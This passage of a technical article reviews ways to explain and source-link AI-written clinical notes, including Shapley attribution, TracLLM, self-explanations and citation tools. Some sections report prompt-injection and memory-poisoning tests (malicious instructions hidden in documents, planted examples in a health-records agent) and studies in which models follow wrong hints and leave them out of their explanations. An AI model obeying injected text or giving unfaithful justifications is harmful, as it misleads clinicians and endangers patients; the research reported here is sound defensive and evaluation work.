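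These choices affect which passages rank highest. In news summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between the scores from two similarity measures, while the scores based on log-probability differed clearly from all the others. They recommend log-probability where it is available because it performed best across their deletion tests. But the 88 machine-learning practitioners in their user study preferred explanations based on a similarity measure and rated them as more faithful, which suggests that how convincing an explanation looks may not be a good way to judge it.

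### A correct score for a false statement

Suppose the model writes N3, "Chest clear on auscultation", with probability 0.70 without the transcript and 0.74 with all of it, and that the whole gain comes from T5. The Shapley value of T5 is then 0.04, and every other line gets zero.

Shapley values don't credit the 0.70 to any player. It comes from the model's training, the instructions and the part of the note the model has already written, which includes the word "cough". Under the efficiency property, the scores add up to only the gain over the empty transcript, so they leave out nearly all of what produced the sentence.

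A heatmap makes this worse because software commonly scales the colours so that the highest score gets the deepest one. For N3, the most strongly highlighted line would be T5, which contradicts the note. Its score is only 0.04, but it would look as important as T3 did for N2 with a score of 0.6.

Printing the 0.70 next to the heatmap would help by showing the doctor that the model was likely to write the sentence whatever the patient said. But a high starting probability doesn't show that a statement is wrong. If the model would write "no fever" with probability 0.85 without the transcript and 0.90 with it, T2 gets at most 0.05, even though T2 fully supports the statement.

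Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained models further on one collection of cybersecurity documents, then asked multiple-choice questions with six passages attached, three from that collection and three based on documents the models had not seen in this training. The extra training changed which passages four attribution methods ranked highest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement between rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the scores to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

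Their experiment concerns exam questions. Clinical notes differ because no model has learned this patient's history in training, but models have learned what histories usually look like, so the effect may be much the same for a routine finding. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the search for influences contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution. T3 corroborates "Takes warfarin" whichever model wrote the sentence, but T3's Shapley value can change when the vendor updates the model, even if the transcript and the note stay the same.

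### The cost of every subset

A computer can easily try all $2^6 = 64$ subsets of six sentences. Forty sentences have $2^{40}$ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion, and trying them all at one run per second would take 35,000 years. A ten-minute consultation can easily contain more than forty sentences.

Practical methods therefore work with a sample. Some draw random orders and average over them. Another method, KernelSHAP, is part of the SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, KernelSHAP fits a linear model that predicts the payoff from which pieces are present, and gives most weight to very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single piece is easiest to see. If it includes every subset, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic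 explanations) also fits a linear model to altered inputs but weights them differently, so its coefficients are generally not Shapley values. *ContextCite* uses a variant of LIME.

Sampling makes the scores vary from run to run, as Horovicz and Goldshmidt acknowledge for TokenSHAP. Their method also departs from the Shapley formula because it scores a word by subtracting the average payoff of the sampled subsets without it from the average of those with it. This gives all subsets equal weight, so it doesn't guarantee efficiency. In their main test, they inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the real words scored higher. The gap between real and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for random scores, a modest advantage.

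Testing the additional subsets may not improve the explanations much either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared a local version of Shapley values with removing one piece at a time. Both methods scored 59.9 on a deletion test for question answering, and they scored 14.7 and 14.1, respectively, on one set of news summaries. Shapley values help mainly where passages overlap or depend on each other.

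### When the model's answers are random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same subset can produce a different note, and a different similarity score, each time. Naudot and colleagues worked out which of Shapley's requirements survive this. (The problem mostly disappears if the payoff is the probability of a fixed sentence, since no one has to generate a new text.)

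Efficiency is the property that fails when $v(S)$ varies between evaluations. In the sum of the Shapley values, the terms for every subset except the empty and full ones cancel only if $v(S)$ is the same each time it appears. In the warfarin example, the value of the subset containing only T6 is used twice, once as the starting point for measuring T3's gain and once as the end point for measuring T6's. If that value is 0.5 one time and 0.6 the other, T3 may get 0.55 while T6 still gets 0.2. Their total is then 0.75, although the actual gain was 0.8.

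Caching restores the efficiency property by storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it wherever the subset comes up again. It also saves time by cutting the runs needed for ten pieces from 10,240 to 1,024, according to the paper. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise, but if the averages are recomputed each time a subset comes up, they still don't cancel exactly.

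A sliding window reduces the number of runs further by varying only a few neighbouring pieces at a time and keeping everything outside the window in place. It then averages the results over all windows. With ten pieces and a window of three, this takes at most 64 runs. However, both efficiency and symmetry can fail, which the paper proves with a game. Four players a, b, c and d earn 1 if exactly a and b are present, 1 if exactly b and c are present, 2 if all four are present, and nothing otherwise.

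| Player | Exact Shapley value | Window of two |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| d | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.00 | 3.25 |

Players a and c are interchangeable in this game, yet the window gives them different scores, and the total is too high. (The paper prints smaller window values, because its worked sums leave out the players outside the window, which its own algorithm includes. The conclusion is the same.)

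In the telephone consultation, T3 and T6 are three lines apart, so no window of three lines contains both. T6 is always present when the software tests T3, and T3 is always present when it tests T6. The method therefore returns 0.4 and 0, the same scores as removing one line at a time. This matters for transcripts because people often return to a subject several minutes later, and short windows can't detect that two distant remarks overlap.

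Naudot and colleagues also timed the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, asking it to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the full calculation, with or without caching, and roughly linearly for removing one symptom at a time and for using a window of three. Cached scores agreed most consistently with the full calculation, followed by scores from the window of three. When symptoms were removed one at a time, agreement fluctuated with the length of the list. The full calculation was itself noisy, and the timings come from two runs per list length, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

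### Two shortcuts

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values efficiently by using a nearest-neighbour lookup in place of the language model. It stores every word of the source together with a vector for the text that comes before it. To explain a word in the output, it finds the stored positions with the most similar preceding text and checks whether the same word follows there. The lookup's simple structure makes it possible to calculate exact values without trying every subset.

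It is good at finding the passage that a particular name or number came from. On QuoteSum, a set of questions with answers taken from several passages, it identified the right passage for 91% to 93% of marked answers, depending on the language model. Comparing the language model's internal vectors identified the right passage for 76% to 84%. On whole Wikipedia pages, its F1 score (0.417) was about the same as that of *ContextCite* (0.412).

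However, the values are exact only for the lookup, not for the language model that wrote the text. When Trinh and colleagues removed the passage that TokenShapley ranked highest, the language model's log-probability for its answer often hardly changed. With Llama 3 on questions that combine several documents, it fell by 0.88, compared with 41.66 when they removed the passage that *ContextCite* ranked highest. TokenShapley did much better on another dataset with a different model, but one can't assume that its top passage is the one that mattered.

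It also requires exact matches between words. "Monday" appears nowhere in the transcript of the phone call, so every source word would score zero for it. That blank result would be a useful warning here, but the same blank would appear if the patient had said "blood thinner" and the note correctly said "warfarin". For N3, "chest" has a match in T5, so the misleading highlight would return.

TracLLM keeps the language model and narrows the search instead. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe a procedure that would run as follows for 200 passages, if one wanted the five most influential:

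1. Split the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group as a single player, for example with Shapley values from random orders.
3. Keep the five best groups and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and score again, until every group is a single passage.

In their main test, they hid a malicious instruction in five places in a long document, so that the model gave a wrong answer, and asked each method for the five passages most responsible. These are the results for documents of about 11,000 words:

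| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| LIME, as in *ContextCite* | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |

Precision is the share of the chosen passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of the malicious passages that the method found. Removing one passage at a time fails because the other four copies of the instruction remain. TracLLM matches a thorough Shapley calculation in less than a quarter of the time.

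The method in the last row, which shows the model one passage at a time, takes four seconds and works as well as both of the others because each malicious instruction is enough by itself to cause the wrong answer. It works poorly when an output depends on two passages together. When Wang and colleagues split the attack into two parts that had to work jointly, it found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. A clinical note contains some statements that one passage can support and others that depend on several. The patient's remark about warfarin is enough for N2, whereas a sentence such as "early INR because of doxycycline" would depend on at least two lines.

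TracLLM's final scores are not Shapley values. It averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions, to keep uninformative orders from diluting the score, and then takes the highest result from several scoring methods. In the warfarin example, keeping only the larger of each passage's two contributions would give T3 0.8 and T6 0.4, for a total of 1.2, which is more than the whole transcript contributed. This does no harm in a search. But TracLLM always returns as many passages as the user requested, even for a sentence that the model wrote without drawing on the transcript. Explaining one answer also takes almost seven minutes on average on a server with four high-end graphics processors, and a clinician is unlikely to wait that long.

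### LIME and SHAP on clinical text

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) examines how explanations of this family behave on real hospital documents. The paper discusses both LIME and SHAP, but the researchers ran only LIME. They trained a classifier on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the stay was longer than the median. The classifier did not generate text.

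In 20 test cases, removing the one or two words with the highest LIME scores sharply reduced the classifier's confidence. After three or four words, further removals made little difference, so a display with ten coloured words would contain six or more that hardly mattered. Many of the top words also looked trivial, such as "and", "Your" and the underscores that mark removed personal details. The list of supposedly uninformative words includes "no", but in a clinical record "no" can indicate that a symptom is absent, so a method that ignored it would be worse. LIME's fault was scoring "no" separately from the word it negates.

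The researchers also wrote an artificial note about a patient with chest pain and had LIME delete words at random. The classifier gave 86 of the 500 resulting versions a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to gibberish. LIME calculates its scores from the classifier's outputs on such texts, as do SHAP and most other methods based on removal. The example is a somewhat unfair test of the classifier, because even the intact note was far from the kidney-stone summaries in its training data. The paper also lists instability among its findings, but the researchers inferred this from LIME's use of random samples and didn't report how much the scores changed between repeated runs.

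*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026), a larger study, did run SHAP, again on a classifier. The model judges whether medical research papers are methodologically rigorous. SHAP and integrated gradients scored similarly on a deletion test across 200 papers (0.222 and 0.225), but their scores for individual words had a correlation of only 0.367. Two explanations of the same decision can therefore perform equally well on a test and still highlight quite different words. Some of the disagreement may come from approximation, because the SHAP version grouped words together and used only 86 altered inputs for a text of 512 tokens.

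None of these experiments measured how LIME or SHAP performs on a clinical note that a language model wrote.

### Auditing a pipeline offline

Developers are in a better position to use Shapley values than clinicians, because they can let a calculation run overnight, repeat it to see how much the scores vary and look for patterns across many patients. In the study of research papers, adding up the scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "randomized", "blind" and "cohort", which fit the criteria human reviewers use. If it had relied on the year of publication or the journal's name, the same analysis could have exposed that.

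Shapley-value explanations can also help find which input caused a known error. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on EHRAgent, an AI agent for electronic health records that consults examples of earlier tasks. They planted three malicious examples among 50, which made the attacks succeed 74% to 93% of the time, depending on the type of attack. TracLLM found nearly all of the planted examples, and removing the five texts it picked out cut the success rate to between 0% and 7%. Once someone has noticed a wrong dose in a chart summary, a documentation team could use the same approach to trace it to the outdated medication list it came from.

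Shapley values can also measure how much a model relies on habit. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses them to divide an answer about an image between the image and the words of the question, to detect models that answer from the wording alone. For the invented chest examination, a developer can start with a test that takes much less computation. Running the model twice per note, once with the full transcript and once with none, gives the 0.74 and the 0.70. If the two numbers are that close across thousands of telephone consultations, the model is writing examination findings by default, and the developer can change the prompt and measure again.

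## Explanations the model writes about its own text

Comparing probabilities such as 0.74 and 0.70 requires a developer with access to them. Anyone can ask the model why it wrote "Chest clear on auscultation" and get an answer that a doctor can readily understand. But the model generates this explanation the same way it generated the note, one likely word after another, so the explanation can be wrong for the same reasons.

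### Reasoning before the note, justification after it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If $r$ is the reasoning, the model then generates the note from

$$p(\text{note} \mid s, r)$$

so the reasoning can change what the note contains. If it includes "This was a phone call, so there are no examination findings", N3 becomes less likely. The model may still write N3, because nothing forces the note to follow from the reasoning.

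A justification requested afterwards comes from

$$p(e \mid s, \text{note}, q)$$

where $e$ is the explanation and $q$ is the doctor's question. The note already exists, so nothing in $e$ can have influenced it. At best, $e$ describes the causes correctly.

Suppose the doctor asks about N3 and the model replies, "The doctor addressed the chest during the call, and the patient had no fever, which is consistent with clear lungs." This reply is invented, but a model could plausibly write it because the question implies that there was a reason, T5 mentions the chest, and T2 contains a medical fact that fits. Under the probabilities assumed earlier, the true explanation would be that the model usually reports a clear chest when a patient has a cough. Medical writing rarely gives reasons of that kind, so the model is unlikely to give one.

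The model might instead reread T5 and withdraw the statement. That would help the doctor, but it would answer the different question of whether the transcript supports N3.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experimental evidence. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When a hint named a wrong option as correct, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. Following an explicit hint is perhaps unsurprising in a model trained to follow instructions. Leaving the hint out of the explanation matters more here, because a reader would not learn what had changed the answer.

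### Testing an explanation by changing the input

The hint experiment is one version of a general test: change something in the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this into a score. They used 30 exam questions, each describing a patient, and had another model remove one fact at a time. The effect of fact $C$ on the answer is

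$$\text{CE}(C) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{-C}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $x$ is the question and $x_{-C}$ is the question without the fact. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they are identical. The researchers also counted how often the explanations implied that the fact had mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mentions across the facts in a question. It approaches 1 if the explanations mention influential facts often and irrelevant ones rarely.

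In one question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses hospital meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. These are the results for three of the facts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Fact | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
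| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

No explanation mentioned the fact with the largest effect. The average scores over the 30 questions were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. The uncertainty is large (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so these scores don't reliably rank the models, but a score near 1 is unlikely for any of them.

Other researchers start from the explanation and remove the facts it cites. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* with six models and 150 exam questions, and only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Afolabi and colleagues had models quote the exam question at each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time, which made a difference for about 10% of the steps.

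These low percentages make the problem look worse than it is. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and removing one at a time underestimates the influence of clues that overlap, as it did with the warfarin and the INR test. An explanation that lists five clues can be accurate even if no single clue determined the answer.

Bolla and colleagues also found that cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%), and less when a model gave the same answer every time. They warn that accurate, consistent models may therefore be rationalising. Another explanation is that a model nearly split between two options may switch when anything is deleted, relevant or not, while a model that strongly favours one option will not. The paper's worked example counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cited concept that changed the answer, but the printed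 case never mentions that diagnosis, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

### Explanations that help predict the model

A more favourable result comes from a test that asks whether an explanation is useful for prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

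$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong.

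This study described each patient with a short list of categories, such as age band and type of chest pain, which makes similar cases easy to find. The idea also applies to a note. If the model wrote N3 because the doctor "addressed the chest", it should not write N3 for a call in which nobody mentions the chest. A developer can delete T5 and check whether N3 becomes less likely. With the earlier numbers, N3 stays almost as likely, so the explanation fails.

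### Comparing the explanation with attribution scores

Another check is input attribution, in which software scores each word of the input twice, once for its influence on the answer and once for its influence on the explanation, and compares the rankings. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, did this for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions, with five explanations for most of the comparisons. On a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation for one small model was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a form of integrated gradients.

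They then trained the model to prefer the most consistent of its five explanations over the least consistent. The LIME correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and accuracy hardly changed. Training the model to imitate the best explanations instead lowered the correlation to 0.107. The improvement from preference training mostly disappeared when they measured it with a different attribution method. This is less surprising given that they also found that LIME and integrated gradients picked the same best explanation about one time in five, the rate expected by chance with five to choose from.

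Even a high correlation would not show that N3 is correct, because the model could use T5 both when writing the statement and when justifying it.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models directly to explain their answers faithfully. They inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" in a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then rewarded the model for mentioning the word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. Before training, whether the model mentioned a word was almost uncorrelated with the word's influence on the answer. After training, the correlation was 0.54 for one small model and 0.40 for another.

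In a second version, the inserted text was a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and the correlations reached 0.66 and 0.61. The paper gives the same two figures for a separate experiment, in which the models only had to say whether the hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be a misprint. The researchers also note that they recorded each word's influence before training and never updated it. Part of the gain may therefore come from changes in the models' answers rather than better explanations. Training on inserted words barely transferred to hints, so it is hard to predict how such training would work on a consultation.

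### Tests on clinical material

*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used real patients rather than the invented ones in exam questions. Its system, Cedar, reads the hospital records of young people with diabetes, predicts outcomes such as high blood pressure, and lists the values it cites for each prediction in a fixed table. Only 4 of 70,246 cited values failed to match the chart. The values also had some influence on the predictions. Hiding the ten most important ones moved the prediction by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten random values.

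Two specialists then read Cedar's evidence and reasoning for 63 cases, without seeing its prediction or the rest of the chart, and named the prediction that the reasoning supported. In 29 of the 31 cases that Cedar had got wrong, at least one specialist named the same wrong prediction. The task made this agreement more likely, because the specialists had to say which prediction the reasoning supported, not whether it was correct. Even so, accurate citations and sensible reasoning gave them almost no sign of which predictions were wrong.

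Models that quote freely are less reliable. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested two language models on 250 clinical-trial protocols, and 16% to 19% of their supposedly verbatim quotations were not in the protocol. For 37% of the protocols, one of the models gave exactly the same probability after the researchers had deleted all the evidence it cited. Software can easily catch false quotations by searching the source for the quoted words, but checking whether the cited evidence affected the probability requires running the model again without that evidence.

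*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) also used hospital text, testing the faithfulness of attention highlights from models that assign diagnosis codes. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, call faithfulness the weakest-covered part of the field and found only one study that tested it clinically, by Afolabi and colleagues. They missed at least the study by Matton and colleagues, but they are right about the larger gap, which is the lack of tests on free text based on a patient's record over time. None of the experiments above tested explanations of a generated note, which would also be harder to test because a note contains dozens of statements and no single answer that can flip.

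### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians in the United States to compare four kinds of explanation. About 78% were nurses and 9% were doctors. A classifier had read admission notes from intensive care and predicted whether each patient would die in hospital. Each participant saw one example of each kind:

| Explanation | What the participant saw | Main reactions |
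|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | GPT-4's top three reasons for and against the prediction | First choice of 15; 16 called it intuitive and 15 accurate |
| LIME | Words coloured by their estimated effect | First choice of 12; 14 said the words matched their own thinking |
| Similar past patients | Three patients with the predicted outcome | Helped build trust, but 14 wanted better matches |
| Attention highlights | The 30% of words with the most attention | Nobody's first choice; 21 found the words irrelevant |

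Participants also found the rationales the most understandable and reasonable, and none rated them negatively. They liked that the rationales were concise and thought they could help explain a case to patients. Some wanted confidence levels or references to clinical guidelines, and one found the reasoning about a medication allergy weak. Several complained that the attention method highlighted words like "of" and "with".

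The classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4 wrote plausible reasons for them from the admission note and the classifier's output. GPT-4 therefore wrote the favourite explanation without access to the classifier's workings, whereas the least popular explanation came directly from them. Participants used "accurate" to mean that an explanation matched their expectations, and the researchers had already screened out examples with obvious errors. The survey shows which explanations clinicians like to read. It did not measure whether the explanations were faithful or helped anyone notice a wrong prediction, and it did not involve generated notes.

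Readers can even prefer the worse explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, but one way of prompting them made their explanations look more human and less faithful. In at least one experiment, written explanations made readers miss more errors.

### What a written reason can add

Highlighted passages cannot show how one fact leads to another. In the phone call, the patient takes warfarin (T3), and the doctor prescribes doxycycline and orders an INR test (T6). A colleague who sees both lines highlighted may still wonder why the test is so soon. A written explanation can give the reason: "Doxycycline can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so the INR needs an early check." No line of the transcript contains that inference. Many diagnoses similarly follow from a combination of findings that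 no single passage states.

The sentence is useful even if it played no part in how the model wrote the note. A clinician can check the two facts against the transcript and the link between them against medical knowledge, as they would a colleague's argument. The explanation of N3 fails the same check because the absence of fever does not show that anyone listened to the chest.

The model can give a good reason for a plan that has a wrong detail in it. The reason for an early INR fits Monday about as well as Friday, so it would not reveal the error in N4. It might also discourage the doctor from checking T6, by making the plan sound sensible. The rationale has to stay out of the note, because the doctor never gave it during the call and the transcript would not support it.

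## Linking each statement to its source

A doctor checking N4 needs to see T6, the line with the right day, more than a reason for ordering the test early. A source link connects a statement in the note to the passage offered as its evidence, so clicking "INR on Monday" would show "INR blood test on Friday" beside it. The software only finds the passage, and the doctor judges whether it supports the statement.

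A reader who only wants to check a statement doesn't need its source link to reflect how the model wrote it. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) create links with a separate set of prompts after the summary is written, and they acknowledge that these links may not reflect how the model produced the text.

### Measuring a link

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, define two measures of link quality. They wrote the definitions for citations of medical papers, but these work just as well for a patient's record. A judge, who may be a person or another model, compares a statement $s$ with a cited passage $c$. The result, $\text{Attr}(s,c)$, is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Then

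$$\text{recall}(s) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \text{Attr}(s,\, c_1 \cup \dots \cup c_n) = 1$$

$$\text{precision}(c_i) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \text{Attr}(s, c_i) > 0$$

and both are 0 otherwise. Recall asks whether all the cited passages together support the whole statement. Precision asks whether each passage supports at least part of it.

Suppose N4 links to T6. The precision is 1, because T6 supports the doxycycline and the INR order. The recall is 0, because nothing supports "Monday". A tool can therefore have perfect precision on a note that gives the wrong day for a blood test. Low recall can mean either that a statement is unsupported or that the software missed a link. If N1 ("Cough 10 days, no fever") links only to T1, its recall is also 0, even though T1 and T2 together support the statement.

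Shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same data, usually use the two words as the TracLLM test did and count a link as correct if human annotators also chose it.

### Matching after the note is written

Traceable Text uses GPT-4 to write a summary, split it into small claims, and match each claim to a passage in the source. When the reader hovers over a claim, the matching passage lights up beside it. A claim without a match stays uncoloured, a sign that the record may contain nothing to support it.

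Clinical informatics fellows checked 159 of these links, from ten medical notes. They found 129 (81%) completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. One of the slightly-off links matched "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation of the nose and throat that often, but not always, causes both symptoms. The wrong links came largely from hallucinations in the summary, for which no correct passage existed. A model that hallucinated less would therefore raise the 81% even if the matching stayed the same.

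A link that counts as wrong can still help a reader find an error. In one published example, the summary included a statement that the doctor had requested tests to monitor blood pressure, but the link led to a line calling the patient's hypertension stable. A reader who compared the two could see the mismatch. In a small study, readers caught more errors with the links than without them.

*LCDS* (Yuan, Rui and colleagues, 2025), a system for writing discharge summaries, uses a similar method with one improvement. The software gives every sentence in the patient's record an identifier. Once the summary is complete, GPT-4o receives each summary sentence and returns only the identifiers of the record sentences that support it. The software then highlights those sentences in the record. GPT-4o can still pick the wrong sentence, but it can't misquote one, because the displayed text comes straight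 from the record.

LCDS also limits what the writing model reads. The researchers compared 500 records with the discharge summaries physicians had written from them, to learn which fields each part of a summary usually comes from. For a new patient, the system takes text from the most likely field and tries the next one only if that field is missing. This leaves less text to search, but a fact recorded in an unusual place may never reach the model. Medical experts gave the summaries from the system's own fine-tuned model 79 points out of 100. That score measures the quality of the text, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the links are.

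The best available estimate for this kind of matching comes from a shared task on questions about hospital records. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026) ran GPT-5.2 five times on each case and kept the links that appeared in at least three runs. On 147 cases, precision was 84% and recall was 76%. Across the five teams on the leaderboard, precision ranged from 82% to 88% and recall from 71% to 78%. So most links lead to the right sentence, but about a quarter of the evidence goes unlinked. Clinicians had written the answers from the records, so the answers should contain few unsupported statements, and these results don't show how the models would handle a description of an examination that never took place.

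### Matching by similarity

A cheaper method compares the embeddings of sentences. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a tool that works as follows:

1. Split the clinical note behind a summary sentence into sentences.
2. Turn the summary sentence and every sentence of the note into embeddings.
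3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the summary sentence and each sentence of the note.
4. Link the summary sentence to the sentence with the highest similarity.
5. Classify the match as "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70, and as "unverified" otherwise.

For two embeddings $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

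which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Clicking on any summary sentence opens the original note next to it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

Clinicians found this easy to use, but the study did not measure how often the links were right or whether they helped anyone find an error. The threshold of 0.70 came from the developers' internal clinical review, and Parambath and colleagues say they did not formally validate it. All three hold equity in the company that developed the tool.

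Yan and colleagues tested links made from embeddings as a comparison for ClinTrace. The F1 scores were 32 to 40 out of 100, hardly better than the 27 to 31 for random links and far below the scores of ClinTrace's attention-based links. These results probably understate how well the click-to-inspect tool would perform, because it uses a model built to compare sentences, whereas Yan and colleagues took their embeddings from the summarising models themselves and from CLIP, a model for matching images with captions.

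### What "verified" leaves unchecked

With invented similarity scores, the tool might classify the note from the telephone consultation like this:

| Statement | Closest line | Similarity | Category | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1. Cough 10 days, no fever | T1 | 0.78 | Verified | Supported, but "no fever" is in T2 |
| N2. Takes warfarin | T3 | 0.92 | Verified | Supported |
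| N3. Chest clear on auscultation | T5 | 0.71 | Verified | T5 contradicts it |
| N4. Start doxycycline, INR on Monday | T6 | 0.94 | Verified | The day is wrong |

N4 scores highest because nearly all of its words match. N3 passes the threshold because both sentences concern listening to the chest. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would reject N3, but it would also reject N1, which is correct, and N4 would still pass.

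These scores are made up, but real scores for supported and unsupported statements also overlap, so no threshold can separate the two groups cleanly. When Yan and colleagues used the same kind of score to detect unsupported statements, its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.76. This means that in a random pair of one supported and one unsupported sentence, the unsupported one looked better matched 24% to 30% of the time.

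To a doctor, "verified" means someone has checked the statement against the record. The software has only found a similar sentence, without comparing the days or accounting for the word "can't", so "closest passage" would be a more accurate label. It isn't clear from the paper whether readers saw the "verified" category on the screen, and participants praised the lack of confidence indicators. If a product did show it, the doctor would be less likely to open the link to T6, which is the only way to discover the error.

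### Citing while writing

A developer can also have the model cite its sources as it writes. The software numbers the passages in the input, instructs the model to put a passage number after each statement, and displays the numbers as links. This needs no separate matching step, but the model generates the numbers in the same way as the rest of the text, so they can be wrong. When Yan and colleagues prompted their two small models to cite their own sources, the F1 scores were 29 to 42, again close to random.

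Asking for a quotation as well lets software check part of the citation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this with 14 models and 222 synthetic questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow each claim with the number of a guideline section and a short quotation copied from it. The researchers then checked three things in turn: whether each claim had a citation, whether the quotation really appeared in the section, and whether the quotations fully supported the claim. These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all claims:

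| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | Has full support from its quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

Copying text accurately is therefore close to a solved problem for all but the smaller models, but choosing enough text to support the whole claim is still difficult. In one typical failure, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, and the quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not include when to start. Some other claims presented a mild recommendation as a strong one or applied it to too many patients. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim.

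A language model judged whether the claims were supported, and it agreed well with two of the researchers on 70 cases. The low scores don't mean the claims were false, since the share of Claude Opus 5's claims judged to be supported rose from 37% to 85% when the judge could search everything Claude had read. A display that opens the quotation in its surrounding text would let a reader find much of that evidence. The researchers describe their test as close to a best case, because they wrote the questions from the guidelines and knew the answers were there.

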